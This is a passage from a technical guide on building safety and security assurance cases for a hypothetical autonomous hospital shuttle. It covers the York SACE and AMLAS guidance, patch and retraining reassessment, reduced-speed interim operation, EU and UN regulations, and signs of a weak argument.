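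The combined case makes conflicts between safety and security hard to miss. In the same example, the claim that the device has the required safety properties expands to cover security properties, so its author has to address any security control that reduces reliability or availability. With separate cases, the security team could correctly claim that one version of the shuttle's door lock keeps intruders out, while the safety team correctly claims that a different version lets passengers out.

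A combined case is harder to keep up to date. If the manufacturer releases a security update every month and each review of the whole case takes three weeks, reviews take 36 weeks a year. The case would also describe the shuttle's weaknesses, and the hospital, its insurer and several suppliers may want to read it. It is also difficult to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, a test that weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be a problem, and the lack of a stable rate for attacks supports their view.

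Safety and security can instead remain separate and exchange information at fixed points. Johnson calls this independent co-assurance and divides it into five steps. The two teams agree on goals, terms and exchange points, model how each discipline works, model each discipline's argument, link the documents, and update the links as things change. One further argument covers interaction risks, which arise between the two disciplines, and another covers whether the people and organisations involved justify confidence in the result.

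A safety case can become inconsistent with the security case it relies on without anybody noticing. Suppose the hypothetical shuttle's safety case relies on the security case's claim that only signed software runs on the drive controller. If the security case assumes attackers have a week and the safety case assumes they have six months, the claim doesn't adequately support the safety case, even though each document may be correct on its own. The record of each link between the cases should therefore include the exact claim, the assumed attackers, the software version, an expiry date and the person to tell if the claim fails.

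There is little evidence for choosing between the two arrangements. Bloomfield and colleagues worked through a simplified skeleton, and Johnson reports only a partial evaluation. Its case studies showed "some utility" in modelling how the two disciplines relate and in finding organisational gaps. For a vehicle with monthly updates, two linked cases seem more practical, provided that the branch on hazards from security features stays in the safety case, because otherwise neither team would be clearly responsible for it. A combined case may suit a small team whose product rarely changes.

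### What the York guidance supplies

Two guides from the University of York supply reusable argument patterns. The first, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole system in eight stages, from defining where the system may operate to verifying that it meets its safety requirements. Each stage ends with a pattern that a team fills in with its own claims and evidence.

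The SACE hazard analysis can accommodate attacks more easily than its examples suggest. It compares what is in front of the system with what the system believes is there. In one example, a robot maintains its speed because it is unaware of an object in its path. Hawkins and colleagues define the hazardous scenario by the situation, the surroundings and the decision to keep going, and treat the mistaken belief only as a possible cause. An attacker who hides a pedestrian from the invented shuttle therefore adds a cause to an existing scenario. The guide also suggests a HAZOP guide word for information that is "erroneous but credible", which fits the operator's frozen video.

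However, none of the eight stages is about attackers. The guide asks designers to consider robustness, meaning how the system handles unexpected situations in an uncertain environment, and fault tolerance, meaning how it handles its own faults. A deliberate attack fits neither definition well. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using their guide alongside others, including SCSC-153B, whose objectives cover adversaries.

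The second guide, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers learned components. It describes six stages that lead from the system's safety requirements to a component running in the system, and focuses on components trained on labelled examples before use, like the shuttle's detector. It counts security requirements as safety requirements only if they influence how safety-critical the component's output is.

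AMLAS defines robustness as performing well on inputs that are similar to the training data but differ from it because of changes in the environment, such as a flooded road, or in the system, such as a failed sensor. A team could meet this definition without testing any adversarial examples. The data requirements, which cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, have a similar gap. A set of a million pictures could easily meet all four even if an attacker had altered 250 of them, especially if the labels were correct. The shuttle's team would need to add a requirement for recording where the data came from and protecting it from tampering.

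The same data requirements can catch a hazard that a security measure creates. If the team requires at least 450 training pictures of people with drip stands and a cleaning program removes 400 of the 500, the remaining pictures will fail the check. Attack patterns also fit naturally in the verification data, which Hawkins and colleagues want teams to collect in order to test the model until it fails. They insist on hiding these data from the developers to keep the test fair, and this also makes it harder for one insider to alter both the training and the test pictures.

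SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the guide covers only activities before the system enters service, not the work of keeping that claim true afterwards.

### Events that reopen the argument

Some claims in the safety case weaken even if nobody changes the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that security controls lose strength as technology and attackers' abilities improve, which may shorten the working life of installed equipment. If the hypothetical shuttle should last 15 years but its signature method is expected to be secure for only 10, the team has to plan to replace the method or retire the shuttle early. Each claim that depends on security therefore needs a review date.

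Other claims become doubtful because of an event. For the invented shuttle, the main ones are:

| Event | Claims to check first | Work before normal service |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a new vulnerability | Any claim that relies on the affected part | Find out what an attacker could now control |
| The manufacturer releases a patch | Delay, doors and isolation | Repeat the tests that the changed software could affect |
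| The team retrains the detector | Altered clothing and tampered data | Repeat the attack tests, and the ordinary tests for each group of people |
| A new supplier provides the lidar | Lidar brake and false alarms | Check for shared software and repeat the braking tests |
| An incident or near miss occurs | The claim that failed, and its assumptions | Preserve the logs and look for the same fault in other shuttles |

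Test results for the old weights don't carry over to a retrained network without an argument that they still apply. The effect of retraining is easy to underestimate because the new network has the same name, does the same job and usually scores better. If a retrained pedestrian detector misses one person in 12,000 instead of one in 10,000, that figure does not show whether a coat pattern that failed to fool the old detector still fails, whether a new pattern succeeds, or whether the detector has become worse at finding people with drip stands.

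A change of supplier can look equally harmless if the replacement part meets the same specification. But the new lidar might use the same software library as the camera, which would invalidate the assumption that the two sensors are independent, and performance figures would not show this. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. The shuttle's team could then see within minutes which claims depend on a supplier that has been bought, hacked or replaced.

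After an incident, the team should find the claim in the tree that turned out to be false. If somebody was hurt even though every claim is still true, the tree is missing a claim.

### A patch that nobody has assessed

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in how the hypothetical shuttle checks remote commands. The manufacturer has a patch after three days, but reassessing everything the patch could affect takes six weeks. Waiting for the reassessment leaves the flaw open while attackers learn about it, but installing the patch immediately means that several test reports describe software that is no longer on the vehicle.

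A patch should be applied quickly, but it should also be checked for new hazards. When developers change a design to remove a hazard, Hawkins and colleagues require them to repeat the failure analysis in case the change has introduced another. They wrote that rule for development, but it applies equally to patching a system in service. For instance, a stricter check on remote commands might take longer or reject a genuine "stop" command.

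For the first three days, the team could disable the remote "proceed" command and send a porter to any shuttle that gets stuck. When the patch arrives, engineers could spend two days reassessing braking, remote stopping and the doors, the functions most likely to hurt someone. They would install the patch on one parked shuttle first. The fleet would then return to service at half speed while the rest of the reassessment continues.

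At 2.5 m/s, the stopping distance is

d = 2.5 × 0.3 + 2.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.75 + 1.04 ≈ 1.8 m,

compared with 5.7 metres at full speed. The difference of 3.9 metres is a margin for whatever the patch may have changed. At half speed, the reaction time could rise from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds before the shuttle needed 5.7 metres to stop. Alternatively, if the reaction time stayed the same, the brakes could lose nearly four-fifths of their force. A two-day test is much better at ruling out faults that large than at confirming the original figures, and this is the argument for running slowly.

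The margin covers only faults that delay or weaken braking. If the patch prevented braking altogether, the shuttle would hit a pedestrian at 2.5 m/s, with a quarter of the energy it has at full speed. That impact could still break a frail patient's hip. The lower speed also doesn't reduce the risk from a door that won't open, and it doubles the time the shuttle takes to cross the ambulance entrance.

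A technician should set the limit on each vehicle's electronic limiter, because a fault in the patch could remove a limit enforced by the patched software. At 15 minutes per vehicle, resetting the limiters on all 50 shuttles takes 12.5 hours. If the limiter can't be reset, the team has much less reason to run the shuttles before the reassessment is complete.

Hawkins and colleagues call this kind of restriction a reduced operating domain. In their example, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed using its short-range ones. That shuttle only has to take its passengers to a safe place, but the invented fleet would run under its restrictions for weeks. Slower journeys could then cause harm, for example if patients miss treatment or porters push wheelchairs along the road instead. The interim argument should therefore record these effects and have an end date.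 If the reassessment isn't finished by then, somebody has to make a new decision, or the temporary arrangement will probably become permanent.

### What the rules require

Current rules cover parts of the claim tree. These four texts matter most for vehicles and mobile machines in Europe:

| Text | Date | Names data-centred attacks? | Names hazards from security features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes | No |
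| EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since January 2021 | No | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Not in its scope statement | Not in its scope statement |

Article 15 of the AI Act is the most explicit about attacks through data. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. The closest provision on security features is in Article 9, which requires providers to consider how their measures for meeting the act's requirements interact.

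The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to the two dates in the table. The later date is for AI that is part of a product with its own safety legislation. Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars, because the act leaves them to vehicle legislation. Manufacturers of other machines should check in the amended act whether Article 15 applies directly or through the rules for their sector.

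The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. Connecting another device to a machine must also not create such a situation. This wording probably covers an attack using adversarial examples or poisoned data that moved a machine towards a person, although the regulation mentions neither technique. The manufacturer's general duty to assess the machine's risks would also cover a lock that traps someone.

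Under UN Regulation 155, a vehicle type can be approved only if the manufacturer has a cyber security management system that covers development, production and post-production. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles in its scope since July 2024. The regulation's annex lists threats and countermeasures, many of them concerning communications, updates and access to the vehicle. The invented shuttle may fall outside these rules, because EU type approval defines a motor vehicle as one designed to exceed 25 km/h and the shuttle is limited to 18 km/h. Its legal duties would then more likely come from the Machinery Regulation, though the manufacturer should confirm this with the authorities.

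ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Its scope covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An attack can produce an inadequate output, but the scope statement does not require a team to consider attackers, so a claim of conformity would not by itself support the third branch of the shuttle's tree.

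A team working only from these texts could easily leave out the branch on hazards from security features, since none of them clearly requires it by name. The locked cockpit door and the heart monitor's virus scan are reasons to include it.

### Signs of a weak argument

An assessor can find many weaknesses by reading the tree and then asking for a few documents. These signs deserve further questions:

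- The top claim covers attacks but does not describe the attackers, so no test result could contradict it.
- A claim about behaviour rests only on a certificate. "The supplier follows ISO/SAE 21434" describes how the supplier works and leaves open whether this shuttle stops.
- The software version in a test report differs from the version on the vehicle, and nobody has explained why the result still applies.
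- Two protections count as independent, but the case never compares their software, suppliers, power or update routes.
- Tests with fog, mud or random noise are the only evidence about deliberate attacks.
- A supplier's accuracy figures are the only evidence that an acquired network has no backdoor.
- Every security feature appears as a protection and none appears as a possible cause of harm.
- The rebuttals are all vague, or the team rejected them all without running a test.
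- The maintenance records list a dozen patches since the safety case last changed.

The assessor should also examine the claim that a remote operator will intervene. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. A remote operator might be faster or slower, but in 35 seconds the invented shuttle travels 175 metres at full speed. The assessor should ask for timed trials in which the operator did not know that an attack was coming. If a real attacker could disable the operator's video or stop command, the assessor should check that the attack in the trials did so too.
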